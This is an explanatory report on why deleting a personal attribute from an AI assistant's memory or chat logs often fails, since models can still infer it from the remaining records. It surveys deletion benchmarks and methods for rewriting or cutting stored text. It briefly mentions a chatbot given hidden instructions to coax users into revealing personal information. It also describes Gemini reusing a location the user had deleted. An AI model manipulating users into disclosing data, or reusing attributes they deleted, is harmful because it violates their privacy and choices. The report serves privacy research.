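# Rewriting an AI Assistant's Stored Memories and Chat Logs to Prevent Inference of Deleted Personal Attributes

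## What a stored memory reveals after an attribute is deleted

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep text about their users between conversations so that people don't have to explain their job, family or diet every time. Much of that text states personal attributes, such as age, home town, occupation or a health condition. A user who regrets sharing an attribute can delete it, but this removes only the sentence that stated it, and a language model may be able to infer the attribute from the rest. One remedy is to rewrite the remaining text so that it no longer reveals the attribute but is still useful to the assistant. Researchers first built such methods for online posts and documents, and by 2026 they were testing them on assistants with persistent memory.

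Take an invented user who once told an assistant "I have type 1 diabetes" and later deletes that statement. Five records, or stored items, remain:

- **R1:** wants a fridge in every hotel room for medicine.
- **R2:** carries juice on long runs and stops if shaky.
- **R3:** asks for carbohydrate counts in recipes.
- **R4:** sees an eye specialist every year.
- **R5:** prefers morning meetings.

Four of the five records hint at diabetes, though none mentions it, and R5 is unrelated. Insulin has to stay cool. Shakiness is an early sign of low blood sugar, and juice is a common treatment for it. People who inject insulin count carbohydrates to set the dose, and doctors send people with diabetes for regular eye checks. Each of the four records also has an ordinary explanation. For example, many medicines need a fridge, and many runners carry juice.

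### What an assistant keeps and what deletion removes

A user's store is all the records an assistant keeps about that user. Chat logs hold the user's and the assistant's messages. Saved memories are short statements about the user that the assistant keeps apart from the chats and reads back into later ones. Session summaries condense one or more conversations into a running description. Products combine these differently. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* mentions all three. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude used to summarize the user's chats every 24 hours and still does on some Enterprise plans, but for most accounts it now saves separate topics during the chat. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* explains that Gemini can show a bulleted list of what it has gathered about the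 user, sorted by category, which users can edit line by line. Most saved memories and all summaries are derived records, meaning text the model wrote from earlier records, and they can remain after the messages they came from are gone.

Users request very few of the memories an assistant stores about them. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Using a language model as a classifier, they found personal health information in 21.31% of the conversations. They also searched the user message just before each saved memory for a request to remember something, in four languages and with some tolerance for misspelling. More than 95% of the memories had no such request before them. The search would miss requests worded in ways they hadn't listed, so the true share may be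 somewhat lower, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. More important for deletion, ChatGPT tended to save passing mentions of symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits, so a store can hold a diagnosis that the user never stated.

Deleting information from one place can leave it in another. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. OpenAI tells users who want a piece of information gone to delete both, and to clear it from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only reduces later references, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. In Claude, memory entries remain after the chat that produced them is gone until the user deletes them, and on paid plans the assistant can also search old chats. In the older version,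 according to Anthropic, deleting a chat also removes its content from the summary. Google tells Gemini users to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect any app that holds it, such as Gmail, because Gemini can pick it up again from either one. Deleting a Gemini chat also deletes the documents the user made in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Removing a line from Gemini's newer memory summary does not delete the conversation behind it, according to TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*.

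If the user with diabetes follows all of these instructions, R1 to R5 remain, because the instructions tell the user to look for records that contain the information, and none of the five does. Claude's default setting addresses the problem more directly. Unless the user opts in, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health to memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example. This rule should keep "I have type 1 diabetes" and probably R1 out of memory, but it might miss R2, which reads as a running habit, and R3, which reads as a cooking preference. The setting also applies only to memory, so the chats in which the user said these things remain.

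### Cues, inferences and identities

An explicit identifier, such as a name, phone number or e-mail address, points directly to a person. A cue is wording that makes some values of an attribute more likely without stating the value. The wording *w* is a cue for the value *v* when P(*v* | *w*) > P(*v*), where P(*v*) is the probability of that value when nothing else is known about the person. The best-known example is in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which describes giving GPT-4 an online comment about a "nasty intersection" where the writer always got stuck waiting for a hook turn. The comment names no place, but GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where hook turns are familiar to drivers.

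Software that removes names and numbers searches for listed types of information, such as people, places, organisations and phone numbers, and blanks them out or replaces them with labels. "Hook turn" and "juice" belong to none of the listed types. Lengthening the list helps only a little, because what makes these words cues is knowledge that isn't in the text, such as where drivers make hook turns. Staab and colleagues ran their material through the best anonymisation tools then available and found that models could still infer many attributes, including location and age, from regional slang and context.

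Attributes could still be inferred after stricter filtering. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used the same donated ChatGPT histories. They had the open model Llama-3.3-70B read every message and removed those in which it found users stating their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then inferred age, gender and country from the messages it had classed as safe. They analysed 600 of its written reasons and found that it also used cruder cues, treating technical subjects as male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American and contemporary interests as young. It labelled about half of the women as men. A cue can therefore lead a model to a wrong value as readily as to the right one, and a user may have reason to want both kinds of cue removed.

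*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory as a fact the system extracts from the user's own words, verbatim or in paraphrase, and an inference as a conclusion the user never stated. In its example, a woman asks for help with a short e-mail requesting sick leave. The system can store the request as it stands, but a model can also infer from it her position at work, how she gets on with her manager, and something about her health. The paper describes this as two hops, from message to fact and then from fact to conclusion.

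Dash et al. (2026) note that assistants retain both information that users tell them to remember and information they infer themselves. In real products the two are stored together, and a saved inference looks like any other memory. The diagnostic traits that Zaman and Hoque found are inferences of this kind. If a user deletes one, the facts it came from remain, and a model can infer the trait from them again.

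Inferring an attribute also differs from identifying a person. Someone may learn that the writer of an anonymous post has diabetes without learning who the writer is. Inferred attributes can, however, help identify a person. Staab and colleagues cite earlier work by Latanya Sweeney showing that location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out half of the US population. With an assistant, the account usually already belongs to a known person, and only the attribute is left to infer. Removing every name from the stored memories would therefore not protect a user with diabetes, because logging in identifies the user again.

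### Who might infer the attribute, and how well

The assistant itself is the party most likely to infer the deleted attribute, in a later session and without anyone intending it. For example, when the user asks for a packing list, the assistant reads R1 to R4 along with the question and includes spare insulin. The other risk is that someone obtains a copy of the store. Zaman and Garimella mention researchers, publishers of public datasets, courts and advertisers among those who now receive chat logs, usually with the names removed. A person with a copy can give all of it to any model, as often as they like, whereas an assistant typically looks up only what seems relevant to the question. Users seem to care who makes the inferences. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences from their own histories, the participants were on average more curious than distressed,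 but they were markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using such inferences than with the company that runs the assistant doing so.

Staab and colleagues also describe a chatbot with hidden instructions to steer the conversation until the user reveals personal information. Rewriting old records offers little protection against such a chatbot, because the user is providing new information.

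A correct answer proves little by itself. A model that answered "no diabetes" for every user would be right about most of them without reading a word. Any test therefore needs a baseline guess, meaning how well one can guess without the user's text, and only success beyond it counts as leakage. The simplest baseline names the commonest value every time. Of the 1,057 users in Zaman and Garimella's study, 456 lived in India, or 43%. If one guesses India for everybody, then precision (the share of India guesses that are right) is 0.43 and recall (the share of users in India whom the guess catches) is 1. The usual combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

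F1 = 2 × 0.43 × 1 / (0.43 + 1) = 0.60

The other three countries score zero. Weighting each country's score by its number of users gives 0.43 × 0.60, or about 0.26, which a model has to beat.

*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026), a study of the requests that assistants send to outside programs, uses a different baseline. The model that infers the attributes first guesses them from only the list of attributes and their permitted values. This captures the model's default guesses about people in general, which a baseline based on the most common value in a dataset does not. If the model tends to guess that strangers are young American men, the two baselines could differ greatly.

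Most of this work stems from *Beyond Memorization*. Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours reading them for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. The readers could see which forum a comment came from and, in hard cases, use a search engine. Nine language models then received only the comments. The best model was right on its first guess about 85% of the time and within three guesses about 95% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Because the correct answers came from people reading the same posts, these rates apply only to attributes that a careful reader could find there. The rate for a randomly chosen user would presumably be lower.

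The best current evidence on chat histories comes from Zaman and Garimella, whose users reported their own attributes in a survey. From the filtered histories, Llama-3.3-70B inferred country with a weighted F1 of 0.86 (against 0.26 for always guessing the most common value), gender with 0.76 (against 0.52) and age, in four brackets, with 0.51 (against 0.23). When it inferred country or gender correctly, it typically settled on the answer within the first 5% of the messages. Age took a median of 70%, and the model placed nobody aged 45 or over in the right bracket. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores more likely understate than overstate what current models can infer. Personality is harder to infer. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained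 small text classifiers on 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people to sort users into three levels of each of five traits. The classifiers beat random guessing in several cases, most clearly for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. The top accuracy was 61%, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, and longer histories gave better results. *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests a less closely related task, predicting from Chinese social media posts which interest tags a user would write next. The best of 14 models found 52.26% of the true tags in a pool where picking at random would find 25%. None of these studies asked a model to infer a health condition, so for the user with diabetes they are evidence by analogy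 only.

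## How a deleted attribute is worked out from the remaining records

None of the four records that hint at diabetes would convince a careful reader alone, but together they point to it fairly clearly. There are two useful ways to describe how a model infers the attribute from the records. One treats the records like steps in a proof, where only certain combinations establish the attribute. The other treats each record as a cue that raises the attribute's probability by a certain amount. The two descriptions lead to different advice about what to delete and what to reword.

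### Sufficient sets and cuts

A sufficient set is a smallest group of records that together imply the deleted attribute. "Smallest" means that no record in the group is spare: take any one away and the rest no longer imply the attribute. The same attribute can have several sufficient sets. Suppose a model concludes that the user has type 1 diabetes whenever it reads both records in any of these pairs:

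- **{R1, R2}:** the hotel fridge and the juice on long runs
- **{R1, R3}:** the hotel fridge and the carbohydrate counts
- **{R2, R3}:** the juice and the carbohydrate counts
- **{R3, R4}:** the carbohydrate counts and the yearly eye specialist

Deleting R3 alone fails, even though it is in three of the four pairs, because the fourth pair, R1 and R2, remains. Deleting both R1 and R3 works because every pair includes at least one of them. A group of records whose removal breaks every sufficient set is called a cut. This cut leaves R2 and R4 in the store. Both still hint at diabetes, but under the rule we have assumed, they no longer imply it.

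Deleting R2 and R3 would work just as well, as would deleting R1, R2 and R4. The latter removes one more record but keeps R3, so it could be better for a user who cooks every evening with the carbohydrate counts.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, write the condition in one line. Let *D* be the records that state the attribute outright and *X* the records that somebody deletes. The deletion succeeds when

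*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set *S*

In words, it removes every record that states the attribute and at least one record from each sufficient set.

Logicians studied this problem long before AI assistants existed. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains that, in this theory, contracting a set of beliefs by a sentence means removing just enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply the sentence. Hansson's *Kernel contraction* does this by finding the minimal groups of beliefs that imply the sentence and removing at least one belief from each. Logicians assume a reasoner who draws every conclusion that follows from the beliefs. With language models, which records are enough to infer a deleted attribute depends on the model,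 and a stronger model may need fewer. Removing enough records to stop one model from inferring the attribute may therefore not stop its successor.

The idea reached language models through research on unlearning, which tries to remove facts from a trained model's weights. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, count a fact as forgotten only if nobody can deduce it from the facts the model retains. In their example, a model has forgotten who Camila Flores's child is, but anyone can deduce that it is Wyatt Ross if the model still knows who her husband is and that he is Wyatt's father. Wu and colleagues built a set of 400 family relationships among 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others, and tried four unlearning methods on four models. The methods easily removed the target fact, but they either left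 enough behind to deduce it or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal groups of facts whose removal would have prevented the deduction.

A well-chosen cut can preserve much of the surrounding knowledge. Wang, Niu and colleagues (*Making LLMs Truly Forget*, 2026) searched two models for chains of facts about Harry Potter characters that supported a target fact. They compared removing the target alone, removing every supporting fact as well, and removing only a minimum cut, the smallest set of facts that should break every chain. Their forgetting score reaches 1 when every supporting chain is broken. With one common unlearning method on Qwen3.5-27B, removing the target alone scored 0.56 and left the model's answers unchanged on 95% of neighbouring facts. Removing all supporting facts as well scored 0.95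 but left only 61% unchanged, while removing the cut scored 0.88 and left 89% unchanged. On Gemma 4 31B, the cut protected the neighbouring facts but scored only 0.58 on forgetting.

An assistant's store is easier to edit than model weights, since a record can be deleted cleanly. The hard part is identifying the sufficient sets, the groups of remaining records that are enough to infer the deleted attribute. The example above assumed these sets were known, but in a real store they have to be worked out.

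### Cues that multiply the odds

Sufficient sets are all or nothing, whereas a hotel fridge and some juice really only make diabetes more likely. Bayes' rule describes how much more. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the user has the attribute divided by the probability that they don't. Each cue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the wording is among people with the attribute than among people without it:

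likelihood ratio = P(*w* | *v*) / P(*w* | not *v*)

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of each cue in turn.

In an invented example, 1% of users have type 1 diabetes, so the odds that a given user has it are 1 to 99 before any records are read. The store holds three cues about this user, each eight times as common among people with the condition as among people without it. Together, the cues multiply the odds by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. The odds become 512 to 99, which is a probability of 512 / (512 + 99), or about 84%.

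| What remains in the store | Combined ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Three cues of ratio 8 | 512 | 512 to 99 | 84% |
| Two cues of ratio 8 (one deleted) | 64 | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| One cue of ratio 8 (two deleted) | 8 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| Three cues weakened to ratio 2 | 8 | 8 to 99 | 7% |

Deleting one cue still leaves a probability of 39%, 39 times the starting figure. Weakening all three cues to a ratio of 2, for example by changing "a fridge for medicine" to "a fridge", lowers it to about 7%. Deleting two of the three records would lower it by the same amount, but weakening the cues lets the user keep part of every record.

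Each cue in the remaining records multiplies the odds that the user has the deleted attribute by that cue's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 8 doubles the odds three times, so three such cues double them nine times. Deleting one of the three records removes three doublings, while weakening all three from 8 to 2 removes six. The more cues there are, the less each one needs to change for weakening them all to work better than deleting one. With three cues of ratio 8, the new ratio has to be below 4, but with ten cues, anything below about 6.5 is enough. A long chat history probably contains many weak cues for attributes such as age or country, so light rewording throughout may protect those attributes better than removing a few conspicuous messages. Testing is needed to tell whether a given rewording really lowers a ratio from 8 to 2.

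Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent once the attribute's value is fixed. For example, among people with diabetes, those who ask for a hotel fridge must be no more likely than the others to carry juice on runs, and the same must hold among people without diabetes. Real cues often fail this condition. Keen endurance runners tend to both carry juice and count carbohydrates, whether or not they have diabetes, so R2 and R3 partly overlap as evidence, and multiplying their ratios overstates how strongly they suggest diabetes.

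Multiplying the records' separate ratios can also understate what they reveal together. Suppose one record mentions that the user's company hired a certain firm, and another names the firm's owner. Neither makes it noticeably more likely that the owner is married to a colleague, so each alone has a ratio close to 1. Adding a record about the marriage makes the conclusion certain. Sufficient sets describe this case better. For attributes such as age, occupation or a health condition, where many cues each contribute a little, the odds are usually more realistic.

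Checking only sufficient sets can also miss remaining leakage. If the assistant mentions diabetes only when its probability is above 50%, the three cues of ratio 8 form a single sufficient set, and deleting any one of them is a cut. The assistant then stops mentioning diabetes, but anyone who reads the store can still infer a 39% chance of it from the other two cues.

*DP-MemView* (2026), which proposes a more private interface to an agent's memory, limits how much these same odds can change. It compares two neighbouring versions of a store and guarantees that no transcript of the agent's behaviour can multiply the odds between them by more than a factor of *e*^*B* in either direction. To keep the inferred probability that the user has diabetes to 7%, that factor could be at most 8, so *B* could be at most about 2.1. The guarantee covers only what the agent's behaviour reveals, so it doesn't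 protect against someone who has a copy of the store.

### Testing deletion on 456 secrets

MemCut (Zhang et al., October 2026) is the most thorough test so far of whether an assistant's memory still supports a deleted fact. It contains 456 invented secrets in 15 long conversations. Each conversation follows one person's work, family and social life for one to three months and averages 2,893 messages. For each secret, the researchers themselves planned the message that discloses it, the other messages that support it without stating it (the evidence), the sufficient sets, and messages that resemble the evidence but prove nothing (look-alikes). GPT-6 then turned the plan into dialogue, and the researchers checked each message against the plan, spending at least 12 hours on each conversation.

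On average, 8 messages contain evidence of a secret. They form about 16 sets of two to five messages, each enough to infer the secret. Breaking every set requires removing at least 3 messages on average, and never more than 5. A secret may be inferred by combining several facts about one person or company, following a chain of relations between different people, calculating a sum, or using the order of events.

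The researchers test whether a secret has survived by asking a question with four possible answers and letting the model decline. The model must choose correctly under two different orders of the options. They validated the design with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, which recovered 96–99% of the secrets from all the evidence together. It recovered none from the best single evidence message, from a conversation without the disclosure and evidence, or from the question alone. The baseline success rate from guessing is therefore zero in this test, and any recovery comes from the memory.

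Zhang and colleagues measure recovery in two ways. Native recovery is how often the assistant gives the deleted fact when it searches its own memory. Residual recovery is how often the same model gives the fact when the researchers supply all the surviving evidence. The difference matters because an assistant can fail to answer only because its search missed the evidence. It might still find that evidence when asked a different question, as might a person with a copy of the store.

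The researchers tested five memory designs. Two of them use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the assistant looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Both keep every message word for word, but Turn RAG searches for single messages and Session RAG searches for whole sessions. MemoryBank keeps the messages and adds daily summaries. Nemori rewrites stretches of conversation on one topic as short narratives, and LightMem merges summaries and discards the original messages. The researchers ran each design with four models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiMo-V2.5.

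The simplest of the three deletion methods removes only the disclosure and any derived record that drew on it. The second also uses the assistant's search to find the 20 messages closest to the user's request and deletes the top ten. In the third, the model reads the same 20 messages and chooses which ten to delete. Ten deletions are more than enough in principle, since no secret needs more than five and none has more than ten evidence messages.

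The table gives recovery in percent for the simplest method and for the third, as a range over the four models.

| Memory design | Native, disclosure deleted | Residual, disclosure deleted | Native, ten more deleted by the model's choice | Residual, ten more deleted by the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn RAG | 56.6–59.9 | 96.3–98.9 | 7.5–10.7 | 41.4–45.6 |
| Session RAG | 17.3–28.5 | 97.4–98.7 | 4.2–10.7 | 54.2–64.3 |
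| MemoryBank | 40.1–44.1 | 93.0–99.3 | 13.4–16.7 | 71.7–76.3 |
| Nemori | 53.3–64.9 | 85.1–93.9 | 25.2–33.1 | 52.4–57.2 |
| LightMem | 62.9–77.2 | 88.8–93.9 | 19.5–23.2 | 39.3–43.0 |

Deleting the disclosure lowers native recovery by 12 to 50 points, so the assistant appears to the user to have forgotten a good deal, but residual recovery stays at 85–99%. Deleting the ten closest messages lowers residual recovery to 48–86%, and letting the model choose which ten to delete lowers it to 39–76%.

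The gap between the two measures also widens as more is deleted. Zhang and colleagues express it as a share of residual recovery. With Turn RAG and DeepSeek, for example, the assistant still gave 10.3% of the secrets after the third method, while the surviving evidence supported 44.3%:

(44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3 = 77%

After deletion, about three quarters of the personal attributes the model could still infer did not come up when someone asked the assistant about them. Before any deletion, that share was 5%. A user who checks a deletion by asking "do I have diabetes?" measures native recovery, which is what the assistant reveals when asked, and the answer becomes less informative as the user deletes more.

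Turn RAG stores only original messages and has no summaries that could preserve a secret after its source is deleted. Its residual recovery was still above 40%, so summaries cannot be the main reason for this recovery. LightMem, which rewrites the most, did about as well as Turn RAG.

MemCut's starting point is also generous, because the disclosure is always completely deleted. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user asks for this in conversation. It puts 135 requests to forget something into 50 synthetic conversations, and some of the requests concern facts the user never stated but that follow from others. To pass, a system must remove the fact, keep it from resurfacing under five kinds of trick question, leave unrelated memories intact, and still be able to learn similar facts. No memory system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests,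 and the fact itself was gone only 7–41% of the time. Usually the request didn't change the stored memories, and the simplest system, for instance, saved "please forget this" as another message.

### Why a search misses the evidence

Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for why so much was left after a capable model chose ten deletions: ten might be too few, the model might choose badly among the 20 candidates, or the evidence might not be among the candidates. To distinguish between these, they varied the number of candidates and deletions on 144 of the secrets.

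With Turn RAG and DeepSeek, the third method left residual recovery at 52% on these secrets. Deleting all 20 candidates instead of the best ten lowered it only to 51% and removed about ten more irrelevant messages per secret. Letting the model choose its ten from 60 candidates instead of 20 lowered it to 40% and removed slightly fewer irrelevant messages. Across the three memory designs in this part of the study, widening the search to 60 lowered residual recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 points. The method therefore fails mainly because the search misses much of the evidence. With 20 candidates, it found a little over half of the evidence for an average secret in Turn RAG and LightMem, and less in MemoryBank.

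The search ranks messages by their similarity to the request, which depends mostly on topic and wording. For a request to forget diabetes, it will find messages about diabetes, including harmless ones such as a question about a news story on insulin prices. It is unlikely to rank a hotel preference like R1 highly, because connecting R1 to diabetes takes knowledge about insulin, which the search doesn't look up.

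One secret in MemCut shows the problem especially well. The user asks the assistant to "forget that the firm we hired belongs to our CFO's wife". The firm is Arden Advisory, the chief financial officer is Ravi Shah, and his wife is Nina Shah. Someone who wants to work this out needs four links, and there are two messages for each:

- **The company hired Arden:** a contract (ranked 3rd by similarity to the request) and a note that Ravi, the CFO, hired Arden (22nd).
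- **Nina owns Arden:** a company filing (14th) and a letter Nina wrote as owner (53rd).
- **Ravi and Nina are married:** a dinner they are hosting (36th) and a table booked for their anniversary (45th).
- **Ravi Shah is the CFO:** the same note about hiring Arden (22nd) and a line in a staff list (141st).

Deleting both messages for any one link breaks the chain, so two well-chosen deletions would be enough to protect the secret. But the messages ranked between the linked messages include a booking at the Arden Hotel, an address on Arden Street and a note about a different Nina in human resources, all of which share words with the request and have no bearing on the secret. With 20 candidates, the model found the contract and the filing and deleted both. It had eight deletions left, but the secret could still be inferred because the two deleted messages belong to different links, and each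 link still had its other message.

The note about hiring Arden first appeared when the model was given 30 candidates. Deleting it would have completed a cut, but the model kept it, probably because it reads like a routine record of a hire. The model found both messages about the marriage only when given 50 candidates, and deleting them broke the chain. Zhang and colleagues point out that every evidence message mentions Ravi, Nina or Arden, so a search that followed names might have found a cut among ten candidates, but they haven't tested this.

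Secrets that can be inferred from a chain of relations were generally the hardest to remove. Blocking the inference requires deleting only 2.7 messages on average, the fewest for any type of secret. Yet excluding Session RAG, 72% of these secrets were still recoverable after the model's ten deletions, compared with 24% of secrets that depend on a sum. The assistant also seems to forget them most readily. Once the disclosure was gone, it answered only 18% of questions about them, because the search that misses the evidence during deletion also misses it when someone asks.

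Breaking most of a secret's sufficient sets may not prevent its recovery, because a single unbroken set is enough to infer it. With 60 candidates, the model's deletions broke 92–93% of a secret's sufficient sets on average in Turn RAG and LightMem, but residual recovery was still 31–40%. Across all the settings the researchers tried, each further evidence message deleted lowered residual recovery by about 13 points. The trend reaches zero only at around eight messages, which is nearly all the evidence an average secret has, whereas someone who knew the sufficient sets could prevent recovery by deleting three. The search for supporting facts inside model weights has a similar weakness, because a cut can only break chains that have been found. Wang, Niu and colleagues kept 1,376 supporting chains from their search of Gemma, whereas a search of their reference graph yielded 2,794.

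The secrets in MemCut are designed, which limits how far the results generalize. The researchers gave every secret a complete trail of evidence, so the results describe what happens when a trail exists but don't measure how often ordinary users leave one. The four answer options also make the task easier than an open question would. In the residual test, the model receives the relevant evidence already picked out, an advantage that a person with a stolen store would not have. This difference may matter less than it seems, since an average MemCut conversation is about 116,000 tokens long and current models can read that much at once.

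The figures look too low for two other reasons. A model can decline to answer when the evidence is only suggestive, and the secret then counts as forgotten, so partial leakage like that in the odds example goes unmeasured. The four models are also cheap and fast, and a stronger model might connect evidence that they missed.

### Recovery from ordinary facts and photographs

*MEMLEAK* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often a deleted fact can be recovered when nobody has planted clues to it. The benchmark, from June 2026, has 113 invented people with 20 short facts each, such as where they live, what they do and what they own. Ten of each person's facts are to be forgotten and ten kept. For 38 of the people, the benchmark also includes generated photographs that illustrate the facts. Three language models judge each answer, and a fact counts as leaked when at least two of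 them judge that the answer reveals it.

When the researchers asked directly about a deleted fact, systems that had deleted the text leaked it less than 1% of the time. A system that kept everything and only told the model not to mention the fact leaked it 17% of the time. The researchers then gave a model the remaining facts about the same person and asked it to infer the deleted one. It succeeded for 55 of 300 facts (18.3%), but never succeeded when it had no information about the person.

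This figure is far below MemCut's 85–99%, mainly because the two studies select their facts differently. Every MemCut secret has about 16 sufficient sets by design, and the model receives all the evidence for them. In MemLeak, the remaining facts are whatever else happened to be in the profile. Someone's home town and diving watch may suggest that they like tropical diving, but many facts have nothing else relevant in the profile, and those count as failures to recover. A MemLeak profile also has only ten short facts left, while a MemCut store holds thousands of messages, so a revealing combination is less likely to arise. MemLeak also gives the model no list of answers to choose from. However, its judges accept answers that only imply the fact, which raises its figure.

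The two results are compatible because MemCut estimates the chance of recovering a deleted attribute when remaining records point to it, while MemLeak estimates the chance for an arbitrary fact in a small profile. For a real user with years of chats, the chance for an arbitrary attribute is probably above 18%, because there is much more text to draw on, but neither study measured it.

The remaining pictures can also reveal a deleted fact. Wang and Zhang deleted a fact's text and every picture attached to it, then showed Claude Sonnet 4 the pictures attached to the person's other facts. It recovered 36 of the 300 deleted facts, or 12.0%. One was a preference for diving in warm tropical water, and the remaining pictures included a coral reef, a tropical coastline and a diving watch. When real stock photographs replaced the generated pictures, the rate was 10.6%. Of the 36 facts recovered from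 the generated pictures, 17 were not recovered from the remaining text, so checking the text alone would have missed them. GPT-4o recovered 9.3%, and the two models together recovered 16.0% because they picked up partly different details. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably recover more.

Wang and Zhang also tried a more thorough deletion based on content, in which a model searched the remaining pictures for any related to the deleted fact and removed them. Leakage through pictures fell from 12.0% to 2.0%, but the model removed 381 of 1,812 pictures (21%), most of them attached to facts the user wanted to keep. They did not try the same approach on text, where a model can reword a sentence that reveals too much instead of deleting it.

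## Rebuilding the summaries and replies that drew on a deleted message

An assistant's own replies and summaries can reveal an attribute the user has deleted. When the user says "I have type 1 diabetes", the assistant may reply with advice about flying with insulin and later write a session summary that mentions both. The program that assembles the model's input can log which messages the model read before writing each reply or summary. When the user deletes a message, the program can use the log to find everything the model wrote after reading it, without having to understand the text, and then remove or rewrite those records.

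### Following the links from a deleted message

In August 2026, a user told Gemini "I live in Paris" and asked about a nearby river, whether people could swim in it, and which museums to visit. The user then deleted the statement, the question about the river, and Gemini's replies to both. The remaining replies didn't mention Paris, but one advised against swimming in the Seine and another recommended the Louvre. When the user asked for a job application paragraph naming a preferred city, Gemini chose Paris.

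This example comes from Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, which proposes a system called DeLLM to prevent such leaks. DeLLM sits between the user and the model and works as follows:

1. When the user sends a message, DeLLM searches the store for the five earlier messages closest to it in meaning. It ignores any with a similarity below 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.
2. It gives the model only the new message and the ones it found, in a fresh session, so no other record can influence the reply.
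3. It saves the message and the reply. In a graph, it draws an arrow to the reply from every message the model read.
4. When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the arrows from them as far as they go, and deletes everything it reaches.

The set it deletes for a message *m* is

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ that the model wrote with *m* in view

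Ohrimenko applies this to a similar eight-message conversation. The user wrote the odd-numbered messages, and message 1 is "I live in Paris".

| Reply | Messages the model read | Deleted along with message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

Following the arrows all the way matters because information can pass from reply to reply. In another version of the conversation, the model saw only the last five messages, so it hadn't read message 1 when it wrote reply 8. Reply 8 still revealed the user's location because the model had read reply 4.

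The first step is to limit how much else must be deleted along with a message. Chatbots normally show the model the latest exchange, so every reply depends on the one before, and deleting one message would mean deleting everything after it. Showing the model only a few relevant messages avoids this but can lower accuracy. On questions about long conversations between two people, DeLLM answered 79% correctly with GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 84% when the model read the whole conversation. On longer texts about fictitious authors, DeLLM answered 89% correctly, compared with 68% when the model read the full history, probably because DeLLM gave the model less irrelevant text to read.

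Ohrimenko tested deletion with 100 invented people who had ten facts each. The user states the facts one at a time, asks the assistant to forget one, and then asks about that fact and three others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4.1-nano.

| System | Deleted fact, before | Deleted fact, after | Other facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, with an instruction to forget | 100 | 96 | 99.7 |
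| DeLLM | 100 | 2.5 | 100 |
| No memory at all | 1 | 1 | – |

For the fictitious authors, accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 95% to 27.5%. The model without any memory scored 32.5% on the same questions, so the remaining accuracy was no better than guessing. With GPT-5-nano and the full history, accuracy on these facts rose from 89% to 95% after the user asked the assistant to forget them. Ohrimenko suggests that this happened because the requests repeated the facts closer to the questions. DeLLM avoids this by not storing deletion requests.

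Deleting messages by similarity of meaning, without following links, did much worse. On 20 of the invented people, Ohrimenko deleted every message whose similarity to the forgotten fact, measured as in DeLLM's search, was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the assistant still answered about half of the questions about deleted facts. At 0.2 it answered 9% of them, but accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a threshold of 0.1, which left only 25.8% accuracy on the other facts. The right threshold also depends on the text. In the conversations between two people, a threshold of 0.4 reduced accuracy on the deleted facts to 18%, close to the 13% the model reached with no memory.

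These results make DeLLM look somewhat better than it is, because the user tells it exactly which message to delete and the test then asks directly about the fact. The test therefore measures something close to native recovery, not how much a person with a copy of the store could infer from the other nine facts.

### Comparison with an assistant that never saw the secret

An assistant could guess a secret correctly even after it was deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by testing assistants in pairs. One assistant reads a message containing a secret and summarizes its memory, and then the researchers delete the message. The other goes through the same steps with a neutral message. If only the first assistant can give the secret, the secret must have come from the deleted message.

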